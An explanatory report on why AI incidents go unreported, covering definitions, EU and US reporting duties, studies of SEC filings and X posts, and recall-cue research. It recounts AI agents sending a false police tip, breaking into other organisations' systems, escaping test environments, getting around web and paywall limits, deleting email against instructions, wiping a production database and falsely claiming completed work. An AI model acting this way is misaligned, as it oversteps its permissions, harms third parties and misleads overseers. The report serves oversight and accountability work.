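# Getting complete AI incident reports: what research on survey recall shows about cues, example lists and peer comparison

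## What an AI incident report is and how an incident gets left out

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. On 18 July 2026, a model that the AI company Anthropic was testing used a public website to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic detected the submission only in late September and told the police on 7 October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

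The tip did little damage. The department had flagged it as spam and never passed it to investigators, according to KSL's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website*. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would publish its own account of this and similar events. But for more than two months, nobody who could have reported the incident knew about it. If Anthropic had filled in an honest incident report in mid-September covering the summer, the report would have left out the tip.

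Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long collected reports of this kind, some to learn from failures and some to hold people to account for them. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine such industries and concluded that one system rarely serves both aims, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to volunteer information. AI has no reporting system on that scale yet. Reports from AI companies depend on what people there notice, recognise, remember and are willing to disclose. Survey researchers face the same difficulty when they ask about crimes, illnesses and the side effects of drugs, and they have tested ways of asking that bring out more events, such as reminders, lists of examples and comparisons with what other people report. How much these techniques could add to AI incident reports depends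 on the stage at which incidents are left out.

### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted against the intent of its developer or user with a real chance of harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both, as the Philadelphia tip was. It was an incident because the model did something nobody at Anthropic wanted and a false lead can send detectives after the wrong person, and it was a near miss because the police discarded it.

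The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the operator (called the "deployer" in EU law) is the one that puts it to use. Anthropic was both in this case because it was running its own model in its own test. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is only an operator, and its staff may see failures that the developer never hears about.

Two measures describe how good a set of reports is. Completeness is the share of the real incidents in scope that the reports contain. Precision is the share of reported incidents that are real, in scope and in the period asked about. Suppose a lab had 50 incidents in scope in one quarter and its report lists 20 events. If 15 of those are genuine and the other five are duplicates, misdated or harmless, completeness is 15 out of 50, or 30%, and precision is 15 out of 20, or 75%. A request for "anything odd" would probably raise completeness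 and lower precision. Precision is much easier to check because a reviewer can open each of the 20 entries, while checking completeness requires a full list of the 50 incidents, which usually nobody has.

Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that outside contributors submit to, accepts any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes incidents, which led to harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that uses a different category, the "super intelligence control incident". Hoefer explains this as an event in which an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator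 had set. The definition does not depend on harm to outsiders, and it excludes events caused mainly by an attacker who tricked the agent.

The same event can therefore count as an incident under one definition but not another. The Philadelphia tip would probably enter the AI Incident Database as a near harm and the OECD's list as a hazard. Under the US guidance, its status depends on whether the model broke a control that Anthropic had put in place. Under California's reporting law, it would almost certainly not count. An engineer filling in a form that doesn't define "incident" has to choose one of these meanings, and two engineers at the same company may choose differently.

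### How incidents become known

Outsiders learn of AI incidents from public databases, reports that companies must by law send to authorities, and what AI labs choose to publish.

The databases rely mainly on news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two best-known ones. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when the paper was written. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they have read about incidents. Human editors decide what to admit. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Its software takes clusters of articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents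 and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), also relies on public submissions, which its staff filter and publish.

The OECD's total is six times as large, but it overstates the number of events. The monitor works in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up article that appears a week later can become a separate incident. Stories about a general trend can also be counted as single events. Mengesha and colleagues ran into both problems when they searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories.

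A more basic weakness is that the databases have hardly any way to pick up an incident that no journalist writes about. Wei and Heim point out that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not from the companies whose staff saw the events. The databases often rely on the labs' own announcements instead. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers an event that Anthropic had itself made public in July, a set of intrusions into the systems of three organisations. The entry consists of a machine-written summary and a note on why the monitor's software classed the event as an incident.

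Voluntary publication has become common in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the events of that summer. It sorts them into four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The company left out the names of the organisations affected, partly at their request, and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have. It also made its own judgment that the real-world impact was minimal. A lab that publishes voluntarily decides which incidents to report, when to report them and in how much detail, and the results vary. Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a health statistics portal.

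Legally required reports have contributed least to public knowledge of AI incidents so far. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, attributes public awareness of the recent incidents to outside researchers, government evaluators, the companies that rogue agents had broken into, and AI firms' own announcements. It does not list mandatory reporting as a source, although several jurisdictions already had it.

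### The legal duties in December 2026

The table lists AI developers' main duties in the European Union and the United States, including those under two state laws that take effect within weeks.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | In force |
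| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers (and in some cases deployers) of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
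| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| White House statement of 9 October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models", undefined | Immediately | No penalty or means of enforcement stated |

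Reports under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act go to the AI Office, a body of the European Commission, while reports under Article 73 go to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody in this arrangement has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. The Article 73 deadlines are those of the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since delayed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will very likely produce few reports, if any, before those dates.

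Article 55 does apply, but it is unclear which incidents it covers. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it notified the AI Office. The Office found the notification insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in, since it arguably had none of the listed consequences. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

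The American state laws set short deadlines but a high threshold for reporting. They apply to only a handful of developers, cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and do not require publication. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below their threshold. Fischer and Presta find that none of the recent cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments clearly met it. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours instead of 15 days but keep essentially the same definition, so they will speed up reports that California's law has so far rarely required. GovAI recommends extending the duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, where most of the events of 2026 took place.

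Little federal law requires AI companies to report incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. A lab that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no leak and no effect on investors, may not have to report it to anyone.

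The White House tried to close this gap on 9 October 2026. After Anthropic had told officials about several incidents, the government's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that doing so was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which doesn't define an incident or name a penalty. Days later the task force asked a Pentagon official to design a reporting channel. This is currently the broadest American demand for disclosure and also the vaguest, and a company that wants to comply has to decide for itself what counts as an incident.

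Researchers differ on which jurisdictions have such duties. Wei and Heim listed China, the EU, California and South Korea as of November 2025, while Mengesha and colleagues, writing half a year later, listed only the EU, California and New York. China's rule requires companies to report illegal content, and readers may disagree about whether that counts as AI incident reporting.

Crash reports for self-driving cars have a concrete trigger, which leaves little for the person filling in the form to interpret. The US road safety regulator requires a report if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash and the crash involved a deployed airbag, a towed vehicle, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, a death, a hospital stay, or a specified level of property damage. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They treat these counts as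 direct measurements, which they do for almost no other figures on AI harm.

### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe an incident's path into a public database as a funnel with six filters. Someone must be able to detect the event. Someone must attribute it to an AI system rather than to human error or ordinary software. A record of it must exist and survive. The record must reach someone who discloses it. A database must capture the report. The event must also fall within the database's scope.

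The same incident can fail at different filters in different organisations. The Philadelphia police failed at attribution because they had a record of the tip from the day it arrived but took it for ordinary spam. Anthropic could have attributed the tip to its model at once, but nobody there had looked, so it failed at detection.

Each stage receives only the incidents that the earlier stages let through, so the losses compound. If every stage passes 80% of what reaches it, 1,000 incidents fall to 800 after detection, 640 after attribution, 512 after recording, about 410 after disclosure, about 328 after capture and about 262 after the check of scope. Completeness is then about 26%, even though the loss at each stage looks tolerable. In general, completeness is the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆, where *p*₁ to *p*₆ are the shares that pass each stage.

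The same arithmetic distorts the mix of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a shocking answer from an American chatbot, which spreads on social media and easily passes every filter, with a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language, which penalises the residents of certain postcodes until the lender quietly replaces it. If, to use made-up figures, viral chatbot failures had a 95% chance of passing each stage and unfair credit models had a 50% chance, about 74% of the chatbot failures and 1.6% of the credit models would reach the database. Someone who counted entries would conclude that the chatbot failures were about 47 times as common, even if the two were equally frequent. The researchers expect databases built on news to be skewed in this direction.

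The product also limits how much any single remedy can raise completeness. If a better questionnaire made attribution and disclosure perfect and changed nothing else, completeness in the 80% example would rise from 26% to 41%. If people detect only 20% of incidents, no improvement at later stages can raise completeness above 20%.

### What a better question can repair

In 1984, the psychologist Roger Tourangeau described answering a survey question as four steps: understanding the question, retrieving relevant memories, judging what those memories amount to, and giving a response. He developed the account with Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000).

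An engineer at an AI lab might be asked, "Did any of your AI systems take an unauthorised action between July and September?" To understand the question, she has to decide whether a test model counts as one of "your AI systems" and whether "unauthorised" covers a model that used a link-shortening service to get around a limit on its web access. She then searches her memory, using the question's wording as a cue. If she remembers the event as the week the test environment broke, the phrase "unauthorised action" may not bring it back. Next, she judges whether the event was serious enough, whether it fell in late June or early July, and whether she has thought of everything. Finally, she composes an answer, and may play down the event or leave it out if she expects a regulator or the company's lawyers to read what she writes.

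Wording most clearly affects attribution. With an example list, meaning a set of named kinds of event shown with the question, the engineer can see that a model's workaround counts even though nobody would call it a breach. The list can also lead her to include trivial events, which lowers precision. A clear statement of scope helps in a similar way at the last stage, because she doesn't have to guess what belongs in the database.

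The funnel has no separate stage for retrieval from memory, and its third stage covers only records. But people often remember events they never wrote down. A recall cue, a word, category, place or date that helps a person retrieve an event, can recover some of these. It cannot restore a deleted log, and it does not help if the only person who saw the event has left the company and nobody asks her.

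Asking directly solves part of the disclosure problem. Some incidents stay inside a company only because nobody asked about them, and a direct request can bring those out. Others stay inside because the company fears a lawsuit or bad publicity. Wording can make these somewhat easier to admit, but it doesn't change the consequences of admitting them. Losses at the capture stage are the simplest to avoid, because an organisation can send its answers straight to a database, which can then record the incident even if no journalist notices it.

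Tourangeau and his colleagues described the steps one person goes through to answer questions about things that person knows. A lab's answer, by contrast, draws on several people, and on tickets and transcripts as well as memory, and it usually goes through legal review. Retrieval may therefore matter less than in a household survey, because staff can look things up, and the response step may matter more.

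Detection is a separate problem, because a person cannot report an incident that nobody noticed. Finding such incidents requires a log review, which is a search of stored transcripts and system logs for incidents that nobody reported at the time. A question can at most prompt someone to do this review. Even then, the search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts that missed an intrusion from January 2026 because the scan left out the set of transcripts containing it.

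## Why AI incidents go unreported, and how many are missing

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents goes unreported, because there is no full list to compare the reports with. Researchers have compared partial lists instead. Two teams took incidents that were already public and looked for them in what companies told investors, and a third searched social media for incidents the databases had missed. In medicine, researchers have measured the unreported share of incidents directly and asked staff why they didn't report them.

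### What companies tell their investors

Listed US companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, along with notices of important events in between. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often AI incidents appear in these filings. They took the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and matched the organisations named in each entry to listed US companies. Most incidents were excluded because they involved private or foreign companies, or nobody the researchers could identify with confidence. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, 238 of them at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. The researchers then searched each company's filings from the 12 months after the incident.

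Companies described only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) clearly enough for a reader to recognise them. For three more, they mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation but did not clearly describe the incident. For 278, they discussed only the general kind of technology or harm, and for the other 22 the researchers found nothing related. The seven incidents in the first two groups mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported about $304 million in charges for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. None of the seven was among the 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error.

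The 1.3% figure covers only disclosures in company filings, so it doesn't measure how complete AI incident reporting is. Chincholikar and Chawla left out press releases, company blogs and earnings calls, so an incident that a company announced only there counts as missing. The figure also doesn't show that companies broke the law. A company has to tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one wrong answer from a chatbot hardly affects Alphabet's revenue. The keyword search seems sound, since Chincholikar and Chawla found no missed disclosures when they read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents. But all 307 incidents were already public, so the study cannot show how many never reached a journalist.

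*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) is easy to confuse with Chincholikar and Chawla's study, which it cites, because it also matches AI incidents to SEC filings and arrives at a similar figure. But it examines whether a company had ever warned investors about the kind of risk that later caused an incident. The researchers pooled 9,001 incidents from three public databases and used language models to sort the incidents and passages from the filings into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. In half of these, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next report. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

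Disclosure varied widely with the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Alphabet, for example, had warned investors about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not about the type involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose risks that could cost them money. This is their inference, since they observed the filings but not the costs, and it fits the pattern in Chincholikar and Chawla's seven cases.

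Companies now warn about more kinds of AI risk. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the company's warnings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies rarely use these warnings to report incidents. They revised an existing warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved after only 23 of the 1,901 incidents. The study also leaves out most incidents, because 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which is private, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

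### Incidents that users posted on X

Both filing studies began with incidents already in a database, whereas Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for incidents that mostly had not reached one. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They were interested in "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from the developer's or operator's. They also counted related behaviour that need not be covert, such as ignoring a direct instruction.

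Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers collected about 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of these. A stronger one read the remaining 183,420 and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant the post clearly showed the behaviour and an innocent explanation was less plausible. After merging duplicates, they had 698 incidents that scored 5 or more. In one, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, a coding agent wiped out a production system that held two and a half years of students' submissions.

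The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of these incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute this to the database's reliance on news, since journalists seldom cover a technical failure that injured nobody. A difference in scope probably also explains some of the gap. For example, a model that falsely claims to have saved a file has misbehaved, but an editor looking for harm or near harm might reasonably reject the case.

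Even the 698 incidents are likely to be a small part of the total. The researchers note that many users who see something odd never post about it, developers often cannot share transcripts because of confidentiality, and less technical users may not realise that what they saw was unusual. The count therefore overrepresents dramatic incidents involving technically skilled people with X accounts. The researchers say the true rate is almost certainly higher, but that only AI developers' internal monitoring data could show by how much.

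The count could also be too high, because some of the 698 incidents may not be real. People can fake screenshots, and a model that misunderstood an instruction can look as if it defied one. In a test on 52 posts, the scoring model agreed with the human consensus about as well as two human reviewers agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents only just reached the threshold, and a minimum score of 6 would have left 182. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, which could reflect worse behaviour, wider use of agents or people being more willing to post.

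### How other fields measured the gap

To measure how many incidents go unreported, researchers need a second source that doesn't depend on anyone deciding to file a report. In hospitals, patient records serve this purpose. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, used a review in which trained nurses and physicians searched 5,375 records from 14 Dutch hospitals for adverse events, meaning harm caused by care rather than by the illness. The researchers then checked which of these events also appeared in staff incident reports or in patients' complaints and legal claims. This method works because doctors and nurses keep records to treat patients, so the records often contain evidence of harm even when nobody thought of the event as an incident.

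The Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services did the same with the records of Medicare patients and published the results in a 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Hospital administrators said most of the missing events went unreported because staff had not recognized them as reportable. Clearer questions and lists of examples might reduce this kind of omission.

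Record reviews also miss events. *What is the NHS Safety Thermometer?*, on measuring harm in English hospitals, notes that researchers usually count events that prolong a hospital stay or cause worse harm, and leave out temporary harm, such as harm from a minor error in giving a drug. Any measure of how complete reporting is therefore depends on which events count. If staff report mainly minor events and reviewers count only serious ones, a hospital that files many reports can still score badly.

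To measure how many drug side effects go unreported, researchers search medical records or follow a group of patients closely, then compare the reactions they find with those doctors reported to the regulator. Hazell and Shakir reviewed studies of this kind in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that in most of them, the great majority of reactions had gone unreported. The unreported share depended on the drug, the severity of the reaction and how researchers looked for it, so a single correction factor would be misleading.

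Workplace injuries have no equivalent of the patient's record, so researchers compare two incomplete lists, employers' injury logs and workers' compensation claims. Suppose an employer's log has 60 injuries, the claims cover 50, and 30 injuries are on both lists. The log contains 30 of the 50 injuries in the claims, or 60%. If it contains the same share of all injuries, the true total is 60 ÷ 0.6, or 100. The two lists together hold 80 different injuries, so 20 are on neither. In general, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of events on both.

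This estimate assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is usually false for injuries, because a broken leg tends to get into both the log and the claims, while a sore back may get into neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low, so the employer's log looks more complete than it is.

Cybersecurity researchers rely on outsiders to find attacks that companies did not report. When stolen data appear for sale or customers notice fraud, researchers can check whether the company had disclosed the breach. Chincholikar and Chawla cite evidence from such comparisons that companies under-report attacks. The comparisons give only a minimum number of unreported attacks, because they miss any that neither the company nor an outsider reveals.

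Some types of incident do usually get reported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife in the United States are reported to the federal aviation regulator. Bird strikes are easy to report because they often leave a dent or remains, nobody has to interpret a definition, and the pilot is rarely to blame. Several groups can also report the same strike. At least ten other systems fed reports into the regulator's database alongside the main one, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the total.

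### Why AI has no such measurement

An AI lab's stored transcripts and system logs are the closest equivalent to a patient's record. They capture what a model did whether or not anyone found it alarming, and reviewers could in principle search them for incidents and compare the results with the reports. But AI logs are less complete than hospital records, which cover every patient. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that Anthropic stored model inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for more than two months, so if a customer's agent had sent it under the 30-day default, the transcript would have been deleted before anyone looked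 for it.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which leaves the developer with no logs of what happens. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should extend to everyone in the chain between the developer and the final user. They also warn that disclosures will be unreliable while no standards exist for AI incidents.

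Random sampling also works poorly if AI incidents are rare. Harm is common enough in hospitals that a few thousand records contain many cases. But if one AI transcript in 100,000 contained an incident, a random sample of 5,375 transcripts, the size of the Dutch review, would contain 0.05 incidents on average, and finding 50 would take about five million transcripts. A lab would have to search for particular kinds of behaviour instead, and would probably miss the kinds it hadn't thought of.

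Comparing two AI incident databases to estimate how many incidents are missing, as injury researchers do with logs and claims, would be easy but misleading. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both draw on the news, so an incident in one is much more likely to be in the other. The large overlap would make both look nearly complete. The posts on X are a more independent source, but they too over-represent dramatic events. Comparing the databases with these posts would at best give a lower limit on how many incidents the databases miss, and only for the kinds of behaviour that people post about.

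### Where the causes lie

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that both developers and users of AI systems report too little. Their reasons differ because developers usually have the technical evidence, while users are usually closer to the person harmed. The table sorts the main causes by the stage of the funnel at which they stop a report.

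| Stage | At a developer | At an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nobody monitors test runs, or the model runs on someone else's computers | Staff see the result but not the steps the agent took |
| Attribution | Engineers take the event for a bug, or doubt that it counts | Staff blame a colleague or ordinary software |
| Recording | The logs expire, or a contract rules out keeping them | The developer holds the logs |
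| Disclosure | The company fears regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity, and staff fear for their jobs | The company owes its clients confidentiality and may be liable to them |
| Capture | The account stays in an internal tracking system | Nobody knows where to send it, or the form takes too long |

An operator willing to report an incident may be unable to explain it without access to the logs. If an AI agent at a law firm sends a document to the wrong person, the firm knows about the mistake but may not know whether the agent misread an instruction or followed a malicious one hidden in an email. Ezell and colleagues note that developers and operators may hold details, such as a model's written reasoning, that other people reporting an incident cannot obtain. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when someone needs to investigate. The firm's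 duty to its client is another obstacle, because a report detailed enough to be useful may also reveal whose document it was.

The best evidence on why people don't report incidents they notice comes from surveys of doctors and nurses. Evans and colleagues, in *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (2006), surveyed both groups in South Australian hospitals. The reason both gave most often was that they never heard what came of their reports. Doctors also said that the form took too long and that some incidents seemed too trivial to report. Nurses said they saw little point in reporting near misses and forgot to report when the ward was busy.

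Most of these reasons are mundane, and an AI company could address several of them with a shorter form and a reply to each report. But such surveys may understate how often fear stops people from reporting, since people can more easily admit to forgetting a form than to protecting themselves or a colleague. Clinicians also work under professional rules and have decades of experience with incident reporting. An engineer at an AI lab may never have filed an incident report, so doubt about what counts as an incident is probably a bigger obstacle for her than for a nurse.

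Companies have their own reasons not to report incidents. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they learn from incidents. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They propose making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest. Reporting also does the most harm to the reputations of companies that look hardest for incidents, because a lab that searches its logs and publishes ten incidents looks worse than one that never searched.

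*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* found no relationship between the number of incidents an English hospital reported and either its patients' satisfaction or its death rate, adjusted for expected deaths. Hospitals that reported more incidents faced fewer legal claims, possibly because good reporting goes with good handling of mistakes, though the data cannot establish this. These findings are a reason not to rank AI labs by the number of incidents they disclose.

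### Fear among staff

Employees can have more to lose than their company does. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the company said an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

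The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

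The public accounts don't settle who is right, but for incident reporting that may matter less than what other employees conclude. An AI lab employee who is unsure which details she may share with an outside investigator now knows that three people lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information. She has a reason to say less even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Whether staff have become less willing to report is unknown, and a survey by their employer might not reveal it, since the same fear would affect their answers.

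### Mistakes, choices and safe harbours

Some of these causes, such as forgetting an event or not realising that it counts, are failures of memory or understanding, which better questions can reduce. With confidentiality, liability, reputation and fear, the person remembers the incident and knows that it counts, but decides not to report it. Effort involves both a choice and a failure of memory, because people put off a long form and then forget it.

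It can be hard to tell whether people left an incident unreported by mistake or by choice. Those who say "We didn't think it met the definition" may have read a vague rule honestly or in the way that suited them. One way to find out is to change one thing at a time. If a clearer definition alone leads people to report more incidents, they had misunderstood the old one. If a promise of confidentiality alone has that effect, they had been holding back.

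When people or companies choose not to report incidents, the usual remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects them from some penalties if they report under set conditions. The best-known example is in aviation, where NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collects their reports and removes identifying details. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, proposes a similar voluntary database for AI at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The plan would also make disclosure of severe incidents compulsory.

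The case for safe harbours depends on how easily an AI company can hide an incident. Let *P* be the penalty for the incident, *S* the extra penalty for hiding it, and *q* the chance that a hidden incident is discovered. Reporting costs the company *P*, while hiding the incident costs it *q* × (*P* + *S*) on average. A company that considers only these costs will report if *S* is greater than *P* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*. If the penalty for the incident is $1 million, the extra penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $9 million when the chance of discovery is 10%, or $1 million when it is 50%. A safe harbour lowers *P* for companies that report, so it can work even when discovery is unlikely.

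The same calculation applies to a proposal by Allmendinger and colleagues. They want public authorities to hold companies to account for harms that now cost them little, for instance through fines, so that those harms become financial risks that companies have to disclose. Their evidence comes from incidents that the press had already found, where *q* is close to 1 and a company gains little by staying silent. When an incident is still secret, raising *P* increases the cost of reporting by the full amount and the expected cost of silence by only a fraction of it. Fines for harm could therefore make companies less likely to report hidden incidents, unless inspections or log reviews also raise the chance of discovery.

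The main objection to safe harbours is that they weaken accountability. A company could report a serious failure mainly to escape the consequences, and if the law also kept the report out of court, people harmed by the system would lose evidence they need. Removing names may not hide which company is reporting, because only a handful of labs build the most advanced models and the details of an incident can point to one of them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a system that includes compulsory reports to a body independent of the company, so that disclosure doesn't depend on goodwill.

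Compulsory reporting makes most sense for serious harm, which outsiders have a fair chance of discovering and for which victims may need compensation. A safe harbour is better suited to near misses, because outsiders rarely see them and there are no victims to compensate. It weakens accountability less if it protects only the report itself, so that regulators and courts can still use evidence they obtain elsewhere. Staff need separate protection, because a company that a regulator has promised not to fine can still dismiss the engineer who spoke up.

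## Memory and survey experiments on recall cues and example lists

A safe harbour doesn't help an engineer report an event they have forgotten, or one they remember but never thought of as an incident. Psychologists and survey researchers have tried to recover such events by changing the question, first in school classrooms with word lists and later in national surveys. The gains range from none to a tenfold increase and depend heavily on the kind of event.

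### What a category name brings back

People who fail to recall a word they have just heard may have lost it from memory, or they may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) tried to tell these apart in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. They played recorded lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to 929 high-school students in Toronto. The recording named each category before the words that belonged to it, such as "crimes" before "treason" and "theft". The students had to remember only the words, not the category names. Half of each class then wrote down the words they could recall on blank numbered lines, and the other half did so on a sheet with the category names printed on it.

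The gain was largest for a list of 48 words from 48 categories. Students given blank lines recalled about 16 words, while students given the category names recalled about 35, a rise of 126%. Both groups had heard the same recording, so many of the words the first group left out were probably still in memory. When the list had 12 words in only three categories, the names made no reliable difference, presumably because students could think of three categories without help.

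Tulving and Pearlstone separately measured the number of categories from which a student recalled at least one word and the number of words recalled from each of those categories. The printed names raised only the number of categories. In the lists with two or four words per category, both groups averaged 2.32 words from each category they remembered. Students reminded of "weapons" did no better at listing weapons than those who had thought of the category unaided.

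This suggests that a list of incident types would help most when a person has seen many kinds of event but only a few of each. The heading "getting around a paywall" might remind an engineer of the one time a model did so. It would help less if she had already thought of paywalls and was trying to remember a third and fourth case. She would then need a further question, such as "Were there any others like it?", or a search of the logs.

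The category names also produced errors. On a list of 24 words in six categories, students given the names wrote down 17.7 words on average, of which 15.1 were correct. Students without them wrote 14.6, of which 13.4 were correct. Completeness rose from 56% to 63%, while precision fell from 92% to 85%. Only 1.7 of the 3.1 extra words had been on the list, and most of the others were plausible members of the right category. But guessing cannot explain the gain in correct words. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that it would have made only about 0.16 of the 3.1 extra words correct.

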